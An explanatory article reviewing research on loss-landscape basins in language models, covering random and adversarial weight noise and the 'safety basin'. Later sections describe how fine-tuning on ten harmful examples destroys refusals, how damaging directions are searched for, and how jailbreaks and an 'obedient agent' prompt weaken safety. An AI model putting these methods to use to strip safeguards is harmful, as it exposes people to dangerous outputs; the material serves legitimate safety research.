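# Loss-landscape basins in language models: how far weights can move before abilities collapse

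## What it means to perturb a model's weights

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output for a given text depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. If each weight is treated as a coordinate, the whole model is a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. Every other point is another model with the same architecture, and nearly all of them produce gibberish. A loss landscape assigns each point a number for how badly the model there performs. A basin is a region of that landscape around a trained model in which a given ability, such as arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests, stays nearly unchanged.

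Developers often change a model's weights, for example by training a chat model further on a customer's documents or by rounding the weights to save memory. How much of the old behaviour survives depends on the size of the change and, far more, on its direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models' scores held steady up to a certain noise level, then collapsed. When the weights were moved in a direction chosen to do damage, a small change was enough to ruin the same models. This difference follows mostly from the arithmetic of spaces with very many dimensions.

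### Training, loss and scores

Training sets a model's position in weight space in stages. Pre-training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts the next token of a large body of text fairly well. Alignment training moves the weights further so that the model follows instructions and declines harmful requests, using example answers or human judgements of which answer is better. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset, typically for one task. Every stage uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and takes a short step in that direction.

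Each stage produces a displacement, a list of changes with one entry per weight. A perturbation is any such list added to a model's weights, whether it came from training, a random number generator or an attacker. Its distance is its Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Strictly, "loss" is the quantity that training minimises. For language models this is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. This likelihood score changes smoothly as the weights move. "Loss" is also used loosely for a measure based on a task-success score, where the model writes out answers, a judge marks each one 1 or 0, and the score is the share of 1s. Chen and colleagues used four such tests: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming,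 and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They flipped and rescaled the results so that low meant good, and plotted them as the loss. Safety studies often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) computed the ASR by searching the replies for refusal phrases.

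A perturbation can change a model's NLL without changing its task-success score. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.9, and noise lowers this to 0.6. The NLL of the answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but a model that always outputs its most probable token still answers correctly, so its task-success score stays the same. If the probability falls just below that of another answer, the score for that question drops from 1 to 0. Chen and colleagues report that flat-bottomed basins appear mainly under task-success scoring, while the likelihood landscape of the same model is smooth.

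Researchers cannot plot a loss landscape with seven billion dimensions, so they plot slices of it. For a one-dimensional slice, they pick a direction δ, move the weights θ along it by an amount α, and plot the loss f(α) = L(θ + αδ). Using two directions gives a surface instead of a curve. The direction can be random or run from one model to another, so that α = 0 is, for example, the pre-trained model and α = 1 is its chat version.

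Random slices can make the loss landscape look smoother than it is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, pointed out that the curvature in a random slice is a randomly weighted average of the curvatures of the full landscape. If the slice curves downwards somewhere, the full landscape does too. But a slice that looks like a clean bowl shows only that upward curvature dominates on average, and it can hide a few steep directions. Random slices also miss most of the movement that happens during training. Two random directions in n dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of √(2/(πn)), or about one part in 100,000 for 7 billion weights. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, between 40% and 90% of the variation in the training path lay in two dimensions, but randomly chosen axes captured almost none of it.

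### Typical and worst directions

Close to a trained model, calculus gives an approximation for the loss after a perturbation δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term remains. Because H is symmetric, there is a set of perpendicular directions along which it acts by multiplication. The multipliers are its eigenvalues, numbered from the largest, λ₁, and each is the curvature of the loss in its direction. If δ moves the weights a distance cᵢ along each direction i, the loss increases by ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …).

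Let δ be random noise, drawn independently for every weight from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. This noise has the same distribution in every direction, so each cᵢ averages zero and each cᵢ² averages σ². The average increase in loss is therefore ½σ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is the trace of the Hessian.

An adversary with a step of length r does better by putting the entire length into the sharpest direction. That costs ½r²λ₁.

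Random noise raises the loss in proportion to the average curvature, while an adversarial perturbation raises it in proportion to the maximum. Suppose a model has a million weights, with curvature 100 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the remaining 999,990. The trace is about 1,100, with 1,000 from the sharp directions and 100 from the flat ones. Noise with σ = 0.01 has length 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 and raises the loss by an average of ½ × 0.0001 × 1,100 = 0.055. Along the sharpest direction, the increase ½r² × 100 reaches 0.055 at r ≈ 0.033, about 1/300 of that distance. At distance 10 in that direction, the formula gives an increase of 5,000, but the approximation fails long before that point.

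It would be wrong to conclude that the noise misses the sharp directions. It enters all ten of them, but only about 0.032 of its length of 10 points into that small subspace, and this sliver is responsible for 0.05 of the 0.055. The rest of the length goes into directions where moving is nearly free. In general the ratio between the two distances is the square root of the largest curvature divided by the average curvature. Keep the same ten sharp directions but give the model 100 million weights, and the ratio grows from about 300 to about 950. (Real models need not scale so neatly, since their sharp directions may multiply or flatten as they grow.)

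Typical-case tolerance is how far the weights can move in a random direction before the model loses an ability. Some papers, including Chen and colleagues', use the term "most-case" instead. Worst-case tolerance is that distance in the most damaging direction. To look for the worst direction in real models, Chen and colleagues took repeated gradient steps that raised the loss, rescaling the perturbation after each step to the same length as their random noise. A search like this can miss the true worst direction, so it gives an upper limit on worst-case tolerance.

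The quadratic approximation has limits that matter for reading the experiments. Language models do not stop training at an exact minimum, and Chen and colleagues accept that a small gradient g remains and that some curvatures are negative. The effect of this gradient averages out to zero under random noise, but for a chosen step of length r it can add at most r times the length of g to the loss. When r is very small, that term outweighs the quadratic one, so the worst case is somewhat worse than ½r²λ₁. Under the approximation, the increase in loss also grows smoothly from the first bit of noise and quadruples when σ doubles. If a real model's performance stays level and then drops sharply, something outside the approximation is causing it, either in the model or in the scoring. The derivation applies only to likelihood scores, because a score built from 0s and 1s has no useful second derivative.

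### From noise scale to distance

Each weight adds σ² on average to the squared length of the noise, so noise of scale σ in a model with d weights has a length of about σ√d. When d is large, the actual length is very close to this value. Chen and colleagues note that for σ = 1, the variance of the length approaches ½ as d grows. With 7 billion weights and σ = 1, the length is 83,666, give or take about one. With σ = 0.003 it is 251, the figure Chen and colleagues use for the basin radius of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

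The same σ corresponds to a larger distance in a larger model. For example, σ = 0.003 is a distance of 67 for half a billion weights and 794 for 70 billion. Which of two models tolerates more noise can therefore depend on whether the noise is measured by σ or by distance. Distance also doesn't account for direction. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the weights moved by 3.14 at the higher of two learning rates. That is far less than 251, the distance for σ = 0.003 with 7 billion weights, but fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. In the toy model above, a move of 0.033 was enough to match the effect of noise of length 10.

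### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that the width of a minimum matters, first in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and at full length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error hardly changes. They drew a box around a trained network's weights, with one edge per weight, inside which the network's outputs barely changed. If the box is wide, the weights can be specified roughly, so the network has a short description, and by the principle of minimum description length it should overfit less. Their training method looked for large boxes. They tested it on a small, noisy classification problem where the best achievable error was 9.27%. In ten runs, ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above the best achievable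 error, and their method ended between 0 and 0.25 points above it.

Two decades later, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used the idea to explain why networks trained on large batches of data per step did worse on new examples than networks trained on small ones. The paper measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the trained weights. Across six image and speech networks, the large-batch solutions were about ten to more than a hundred times sharper. In one network trained to recognise small images, sharpness was 8.7 with small batches and 925 with large ones, while test accuracy fell from 89.2% to 87.3%. Much as in the toy case, the loss around the sharp solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the dimensions, and was fairly flat elsewhere.

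*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised an objection to measures of flatness that has never been fully resolved. Many networks use rectified units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output the same for every input. The paper showed that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, arbitrarily large. Measuring flatness by volume does not avoid the problem, because the region of nearly constant loss around every minimum has infinite volume.

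A network with two weights shows that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and gives the same output for every input. The largest curvature is 2 at a = b = 1, but 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. The second point is about fifty times sharper, so a step in the worst direction can be only about a seventh as long before the loss rises by the same amount. The low-loss region extends forever along the curve ab = 1 and has infinite volume.

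Like plain rectified networks, language models have weights that can be rescaled without changing the output. In a standard transformer, attention (the mechanism that decides which earlier tokens matter) depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output the same.

Li and colleagues showed that the problem also arises by accident. They trained one image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192. In a plain slice between the two solutions, the small-batch one looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as Keskar and colleagues would predict. When they added weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, although the small-batch network still did better on new data. The apparent widths mostly reflected the size of the weights. Li and colleagues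 corrected for this by scaling each random direction to fit the network, so that the part for each filter (the group of weights that feeds one neuron) has the same length as the filter itself. With that correction, sharpness tracked test error again.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) changes the measure instead of the slice. It multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight example, a² times the curvature in a is 1 at both points, as it should be. Whether flat solutions generalise better remains unsettled. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) acknowledges a strong case for favouring flat minima, but finds synthetic tasks in which sharp and flat models both generalise perfectly.

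The rescaling objection considerably weakens any ranking of different language models by basin width. It matters little for measurements on one fixed model, because fine-tuning and attacks start from the weights as released, not from a rescaled version of them.

### Two conventions for adding noise

The main basin studies handle this scaling problem differently. Chen and colleagues add noise of the same σ to every weight. Peng and colleagues apply the remedy of Li and colleagues more coarsely, layer by layer. They draw a random direction, then scale its part in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights. Their α is the fraction of its own length that each layer moves, so at α = 0.1 every layer has moved by a tenth of its length.

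If two layers have a million weights each, with a typical size of 0.02 in the first and 0.1 in the second, their weight vectors have lengths 20 and 100. Equal noise with σ = 0.01 moves each layer by 10, which is half the length of the first and a tenth of the second. Layer-scaled noise at α = 0.1 moves the first by 2 and the second by 10. The second layer moves the same distance in both cases, but the first moves five times as far under equal noise. If the first layer is the fragile one, the model will look fragile under equal noise and robust under layer-scaled noise.

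Basin widths from the two studies can't be compared directly because α is a proportion of the weights' norm, while σ is an absolute amount. Peng and colleagues scan α up to 0.5, having found that models break completely when perturbed by more than half their norm. Chen and colleagues' table for Qwen2.5-7B stops at σ = 0.007, where the coding score has already fallen to zero. If every layer had weights of typical size 0.02, α = 0.5 would equal σ = 0.01, and the two ranges would nearly coincide, even though 0.5 is about seventy times 0.007. Real layers differ in scale, so converting between α and σ requires the norm of each layer rather than a single conversion factor. Even if the two kinds of perturbation moved the weights the same total distance, they would distribute that movement differently across the layers.

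Both conventions have drawbacks. Equal noise converts directly into distance and fits the quadratic formula above, but it is fully subject to the rescaling problem. Layer scaling removes the effect of rescaling whole layers but not the effect of rescaling single neurons inside a layer, which may be why Li and colleagues found a case where it made the worse of two networks look flatter. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) lists four normalisations in use, by weight, filter, layer and whole model, and reports that all four fail to stop layer outputs from blowing up in some networks.

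## The view that trained models sit in wide basins

The main evidence for wide basins comes from experiments with equal noise. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why fine-tuning a chat model sometimes damages its existing abilities. That preprint was the first version of the *Unveiling* paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Both versions attribute the plateau under random noise to the stages of training. Pre-training creates a wide basin for basic language ability, and later training creates basins for safety, mathematics and coding inside it. Fine-tuning that stays within these basins should therefore preserve the model's existing abilities.

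The last claim matters most to anyone who adapts a model, but it rests on a conjecture, while the other claims were measured or inferred from measurements.

### Measuring the plateau

Chen and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and an 8-billion-weight model from Mistral. They used only the chat versions, reasoning that base models (which have pre-training but no alignment training) can't hold a conversation and so can't take the tests. The published version also covers vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

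For each model, they moved the weights forwards and backwards along random Gaussian directions and ran MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and AdvBench at each noise scale σ.

On their rescaled plots, a loss of 0 is the best score in the scan and a loss of 1 is the worst. This makes the shapes easy to compare but hides the actual scores. A model that is mediocre at programming and one that is excellent both start at a loss of 0. A loss of 1 also need not mean a score of zero. On MMLU, where each question has four options, random guessing still scores about 25%.

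Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, which is why Chen and colleagues speak of the landscape along most directions. This agreement is more informative at the edge of the basin than on the plateau, where little changes in any direction. Under the quadratic approximation, if noise raised the loss through k equally sharp directions, the rise would vary between draws by about √(2/k) of its average. That is 45% for the ten sharp directions of the earlier toy model, enough to shift the edge noticeably between draws, but only 1.4% for 10,000 directions. The near-identical curves therefore suggest that noise breaks a model through a great many directions at once, although scores built from 0s and 1s follow the formula only loosely.

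### The raw scores

On the rescaled plots the basins have flat floors and steep walls. The unscaled coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B show a floor that already slopes.

| Noise scale σ | Distance (7 billion weights) | HumanEval score | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 | 9% |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 | 49% |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 | 100% |

At σ = 0.003, which Chen and colleagues take as the radius of the basin, the model can no longer solve about one in eleven of the problems it solved before. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 0.80 has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, but the 8-point drop is probably real. Whether the model is still "nearly unchanged" is a matter of judgment, though a developer selling a coding assistant would probably say it isn't.

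The collapse is harder to dispute. The drop reached 88 points at σ = 0.006, but it would have reached only 32 if it had grown with the square of the noise, as the quadratic approximation predicts for likelihood scores.

Chen and colleagues give a noise scale of σ = 0.003 for their statistical test of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, but elsewhere the published paper gives 0.01 and 0.03 for related claims. With 7 billion weights, the two larger scales correspond to distances of 837 and 2,510. Neither can be the width of a basin in which Qwen2.5-7B keeps all its abilities, because the model collapses before σ reaches 0.007.

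The first version doesn't explain the mismatch, since it also gives 0.003 for the tested basin. In that version, 0.01 is the noise scale at which the Qwen plot ends, and 0.03 is one of four hypothetical basin sizes, from 0.003 to 3, for which Chen and colleagues plot a theoretical guarantee. These two values may later have been misreported as measured basin sizes, but this is a guess. For Qwen2.5-7B, 0.003 is the most reliable of the three figures because only it fits the raw scores.

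### Basins inside basins

In all three models, the MMLU basin was the widest or tied for widest. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the MMLU basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the MMLU basin. Chen and colleagues predict from these effects of noise that Llama and Qwen are more likely to forget coding than other skills during later fine-tuning, and that the Mistral model may be more prone to losing its refusals.

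The models also differ in how much perturbation they tolerate overall. Llama and Mistral collapse by σ = 0.004, where their plots end, while Qwen still solves 45% of the coding problems at σ = 0.005. But the rescaling objection weakens this comparison.

According to Chen and colleagues, the outer basin comes from pre-training and the inner ones from the alignment stages that followed. The curves alone can't establish this, since every model in the study had already been through all the stages. The coding basin could also be narrower because a HumanEval answer is a whole program that has to run, while an MMLU answer can be a single letter. If noise lowers the chance of producing each token correctly from 100% to 99%, the single letter is still right 99% of the time, but a 100-token program has no errors only 37% of the time. Coding would then fail first even if the model had learned everything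 in one stage.

Length could also help explain why refusal holds up so well in Llama and Qwen, since the first few words of a reply often settle whether it is a refusal. It does not explain why the Mistral model's refusals fail early. How each developer trained for safety must matter too, and Chen and colleagues say that the size of these later basins depends on the model and the training settings.

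A more direct test would add noise to the same model after each stage of its training. If pre-training creates the outer basin, the base model should already have one of about the same width. Base models cannot chat, but developers routinely score them on MMLU by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Why there might be a plateau at all

Chen and colleagues say they cannot definitively explain why performance stays level and then collapses. They point to a similar pattern in pruning, where researchers delete parts of a network to save memory. Removing some modules leaves a language model largely intact, but it quickly loses its ability to converse as more are removed.

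Chen and colleagues hypothesize that language models have far more weights than they need. In such networks, paths of low loss often connect separately trained solutions, which is called mode connectivity. Many solutions also compute exactly the same function. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together also leaves it unchanged, because attention depends only on the dot products between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that in language models these equivalent solutions may lie so close together that they merge into a region with nearly as many dimensions as the full weight space.

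A rough count casts doubt on the part about exact copies. The rotations of a typical 128-dimensional attention head have 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 degrees of freedom. A thousand such heads would give about 8 million directions in which the weights can move freely, or roughly 0.1% of the directions available to 7 billion weights. Swapping neurons adds none, because it jumps from one isolated point to another. Random noise lies almost entirely outside these free directions, so most of the tolerance must come from weights whose exact values hardly matter. This still fits the broader idea that the models have more weights than they need.

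### From a sample to most directions

A few random draws that leave a model intact don't prove that most directions would. To support the wider claim, Chen and colleagues say a model has a σ-basin on a test if adding noise of scale σ to its weights lowers its score, averaged over all possible draws, by no more than a small tolerance. Nobody can compute that average exactly for billions of weights, but samples can provide an estimate and a lower bound.

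Chen and colleagues find the floor with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard tool for yes-or-no trials. Suppose each trial draws fresh noise, gives the noisy model one harmful request and records whether it refuses. After k refusals in n trials, the floor is the refusal rate p at which k or more refusals would happen only 1% of the time. If the true rate were lower than p, that many refusals would be even rarer. When every trial ends in a refusal, the condition is pⁿ = 0.01, so 100 refusals out of 100 give a floor of 0.955 and 500 out of 500 give 0.991. Using this 1% error rate, they conclude that Qwen2.5-7B has a basin of σ = 0.003 for refusing the requests in AdvBench.

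The test also supports a claim about most directions, because a lower bound on the average limits how many directions can have a low refusal rate. If the average is at least 0.99, at most a tenth of directions can have a rate of 0.90 or less. A larger share would pull the average below 0.99 even if every other direction had a rate of 1.

The guarantee requires independent trials, and 500 requests to a single noisy model test only one direction. Chen and colleagues observe that one draw of noise gives results comparable to many, which makes this less of a concern, but their observation is not part of the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the noise scale tested. Noise of σ = 0.003 almost always moves the weights a distance of 251, so the test covers only a thin shell around the model. Tests with less noise are needed to learn what happens closer in.

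The most serious gap is that random noise can miss a damaging direction, and more sampling would not fix this. If moving the weights by a distance of 1 in one particular direction destroyed every ability, noise of length 251 would almost certainly not reveal it. Such noise typically moves the weights by only 0.003 in any given direction, so a draw would have to be more than 300 standard deviations from the average to reach 1. A deliberate search for damaging directions finds steep cliffs in all three models.

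Nor does a test on random directions cover fine-tuning, whose direction depends on the data.

### From noise to fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues bridge this gap with an argument that has three steps:

1. Random changes to the weights leave an ability nearly unchanged up to a certain distance.
2. Benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise of the same length.
3. Benign fine-tuning that stays within that distance therefore leaves the ability nearly unchanged.

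Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is a conjecture. Unless it holds, a training run that moved the weights by less than 251 could still have left the basin.

The conjecture is also narrower than its wording suggests. Chen and colleagues use "benign" for training on data similar to what the model saw before (in-distribution data), whereas the word usually means that the training data contain nothing harmful. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the path towards it did look much like a random direction. They put Alpaca in a separate category because its data differ from the original training set, and they found a narrower and sharper basin along the Alpaca path.

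There is good reason to believe the conjecture for in-distribution data. Further training on similar text lowers roughly the same loss the model was originally trained on, while noise added to its weights raises that loss on average, so training should do less harm than noise. But few people worry that this kind of training will make a model lose its abilities. Developers mostly fine-tune to add something new, and the further their data depart from the original mixture, the less this reasoning applies.

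Training on a new task may also damage old abilities more than random noise does. Under the quadratic approximation, the gradient of the new task's loss in each direction is the curvature there times the distance to the best value. In the toy model, the curvature is 100 in ten directions and 0.0001 in all the others. If the best weights for the new task are equally far away in every direction, the gradient is a million times larger along a sharp direction than along a flat one. The first training steps therefore move the weights almost entirely along the ten sharp directions, while only about 0.3% of the length of random noise lies along them. Whether this damages an old ability depends on whether the old task's loss is also sharp in those directions and has its minimum elsewhere.

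The harm fine-tuning does to other abilities therefore depends a lot on whether different parts of the training data favour the same weights. Take a model with a single weight w and two data sources, one with loss ½(w − 1)² and the other with loss ½(w + 1)². Training on both settles at w = 0, which minimises neither loss. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises each loss by an average of only 0.005, because the effects of positive and negative moves largely cancel. Fine-tuning on the first source pushes w steadily towards 1. By w = 0.1, the loss on the second source has risen by 0.105, 21 times as much as from noise of the same scale. If both losses had their minimum at w = 0, fine-tuning on either source would leave w there, because the gradient would be zero.

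*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, examines whether pre-training reaches a minimum that all data sources share or only a minimum of their summed loss. Two models can have the same total loss but reach different kinds of minimum. In the one-weight example, random noise adds 0.005 to each loss in both cases, so it barely distinguishes them. A model can therefore look safe under noise but lose an old skill as soon as someone trains it on a single source.

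## The view that safety has a basin of its own

Chen and colleagues treat refusal as one of several abilities that each have a basin. Their work was inspired by a narrower claim from Peng and colleagues, who found in a NeurIPS 2024 paper that chat models kept refusing harmful requests under small random perturbations to their weights, then abruptly stopped when the perturbations grew slightly larger. They called the region where the models still refuse the "safety basin". They reported that capability, in contrast, peaks at the trained weights and declines gradually as the noise grows. If they are right, only refusal has a basin with a flat floor and steep walls.

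### How the basin came to light

Peng and colleagues first moved the weights in a straight line from Llama-2-7B, Meta's pre-trained model, towards its chat version and measured the attack success rate (ASR) along the way. The ASR stayed low over a whole stretch of the line around the chat model. Earlier work had suggested instead that any movement away from the chat model's weights would do harm, because ten training examples had been enough to break its refusals.

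They then tried random directions, using layer-scaled noise, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.5 (which its developers trained from the pre-trained Llama 2). They measured the ASR on the first 80 requests in AdvBench at 20 points along each direction, from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5. All four models had a basin, though the depth and width differed. Neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart, so what looks like a sudden change in ASR could be a slope about that wide.

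Peng and colleagues found the same shape after two changes to the test. They replaced their search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and replaced AdvBench with requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.

The paper also prints some of Llama 2's replies along one random direction. At α = −0.25, the model wrote a fluent answer to a request for a tutorial on computer viruses and still added up a company's spending correctly. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but got the sum wrong. At both ends of the range it produced gibberish, which a keyword search counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The replies at −0.25 fit the view that safety has its own, smaller basin, while those at 0.25 suggest that ability fails before safety. Results at two points are too few to show which order is typical.

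### Is capability really different?

The evidence for a gradual decline in capability is thin. It comes from one model, Llama 2, moved along one random direction and tested on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The curves also don't quite peak at the trained weights. The algebra score has another peak at α = 0.2, and the foreign policy score is slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at zero. These two tests have only 100 questions each, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the bumps may be chance. The same noise makes it hard to tell a gentle slope from a plateau.

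A gradual decline also conflicts with the plateaus that Chen and colleagues found for knowledge, mathematics and coding. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of metric, saying that Peng and colleagues measured capability with likelihood scores. The models also differ, since Llama 2 is older than any model in the later study. Either way, the claim that only safety has a basin is the weakest part of this view, though the finding that safety has one has held up on newer models.

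### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". The safety margin of a perturbed model is 100 minus its ASR in percent, and VISAGE is the average margin over many perturbations:

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)], for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where ASR(α) < 100

They average the result over three random directions. In a trial on Llama 2 with eight directions, the average of three was already close to the final value.

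Suppose a model has these ASRs at eleven evenly spaced values of α from −0.5 to 0.5: 100, 100, 50, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 50, 100, 100. The margins are 0, 0, 50, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 50, 0, 0, which add up to 600. The condition at the end of the formula removes the four points where the ASR is 100, so the score is 600 / 7 = 85.7. Without that condition it would be 600 / 11 = 54.5.

The condition removes most of the information about width. If both walls move in by one step, the ASRs become 100, 100, 100, 50, 0, 0, 0, 50, 100, 100, 100. The safe floor is then half as wide, but the score falls only from 85.7 to 80. A model that complied with 15% of harmful requests at every α would have no wall, yet it would score 85, about the same as the original model. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as something like the average depth within the basin and leave a measure of width to future work. Later authors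 have nevertheless treated it as a measure of the basin's size.

### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE to predict how well a model's refusals would survive fine-tuning, whatever the data. To test the metric, they trained all the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna v1.5 for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) on all 520 AdvBench requests.

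| Model | VISAGE | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Llama 2 has the higher score and the lower ASR in every column, as Peng and colleagues predicted. But training on ten examples was enough to ruin the safety of both models, and the gap between them afterwards is never more than 4 points. That is about two standard errors for 520 requests, without counting the variation from which ten examples were used.

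With only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time. The ASR before fine-tuning also ranks them correctly, and measuring it takes much less computation. Peng and colleagues had VISAGE scores for Llama 3 and Mistral too, so fine-tuning those models as well would have made a better test. The VISAGE scores are also uncertain by several points. Vicuna v1.5 scores 73.26 in the fine-tuning comparison but 77.37 in the system-prompt comparison, even though it used its default prompt in both.

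The outcome also depended far more on the data than on the model. In another run, Peng and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 that pair unsafe requests with safe replies, and trained for ten passes. The ASR ended at 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Llama 2 therefore ended at either 95.4% or 0.2%, depending on the data, despite starting with the same VISAGE score. Because VISAGE ignores the training data, it can at best rank models that will all receive the same training.

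### Did distance cause the exit?

Peng and colleagues explain these results by saying that harmful training drags a model out of its safety basin, while the mixed data keep it inside. They saved Llama 2's weights after each pass over the 100 harmful examples and plotted the path. Because random axes miss most of a training path, they used the line from the starting weights θ₀ to the final weights θ₅. The position of the weights θₖ after pass k is

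tₖ = (θₖ − θ₀)·(θ₅ − θ₀) / ‖θ₅ − θ₀‖²

This value is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, whatever the line's length. The resulting map has a second axis that points towards the model trained on mixed data. On this map, each pass moves the weights further from the start until they leave the region of low attack success rate (ASR).

Any training run that turns a safe model into an unsafe one would produce a similar picture, because the ASR is low at one end of the line and high at the other and has to rise somewhere in between. In the earlier toy model, a short move in the sharpest direction did as much damage as random noise about 300 times as long. If each were the endpoint of a training run, both lines would run from 0 to 1 and seem to cross the same wall. The map therefore shows that the weights left the safe region along this line, but not that they moved further than the model could have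 tolerated in a random direction.

Two results suggest that direction mattered more than distance. The model stayed safe after the mixed run, even though that run made 2,000 example passes (200 examples, ten times each) and the harmful run made only 500. This evidence is only suggestive, because Peng and colleagues give no distances and steps can cancel out. Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Qwen2.5-7B by rescaling the change from ten steps of harmful fine-tuning to the length of random noise. Refusals collapsed sooner along the harmful direction than along a random one, while knowledge, mathematics and coding held up about as well as under noise.

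The mixed run also has a simpler explanation. Half of its examples taught the model to answer unsafe requests safely, and the model unsurprisingly kept doing so. Saying that it stayed in the safety basin only describes this result.

### The prompt is part of the basin

Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's message. Peng and colleagues recomputed VISAGE with each model's default prompt, with no system prompt, with an instruction to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and with Llama 2's own prompt, which contains instructions to answer safely and honestly.

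| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Obedient agent | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.32 | 80.68 | 86.56 | 85.32 |
| Llama 3 | none supplied | 81.10 | 78.40 | 90.40 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 52.65 | 85.66 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 75.54 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 77.13 | 80.18 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.61 | 81.62 |

Mistral v0.1's safety score falls from 74.11 to 20.78 when its system prompt is removed, even though its weights stay the same. The basin therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who changes the prompt can no longer rely on the old score. The drop here must come mostly from the basin becoming shallower, because the published formula would still give a high score to a narrow basin if the model were safe at the bottom of it.

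Peng and colleagues' conclusion that Llama 2's prompt makes every model safer holds only in comparison with no prompt. Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 score lower with Llama 2's prompt than with their own defaults. The wording of the prompts also accounts for part of the original gap between Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 in the fine-tuning comparison. With Llama 2's prompt, Vicuna v1.5 scores 81.62, less than 4 points below Llama 2.

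A model's trained weights can be less safe than others nearby. Without a system prompt, Vicuna refused less often at its trained weights than at slightly perturbed ones. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because its training rarely included conversations without a system prompt.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, gave a similar result. Four of the six jailbreaks that an existing benchmark listed as working on Llama 2 succeeded on the unperturbed model, and some small perturbations made the attacks much less successful. One likely reason is that a prompt tuned against one exact set of weights depends on the details of those weights. Adding noise to the weights before each reply might therefore work as a defence, but Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could tune their prompts against many perturbed copies at once.

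### How later work has used the score

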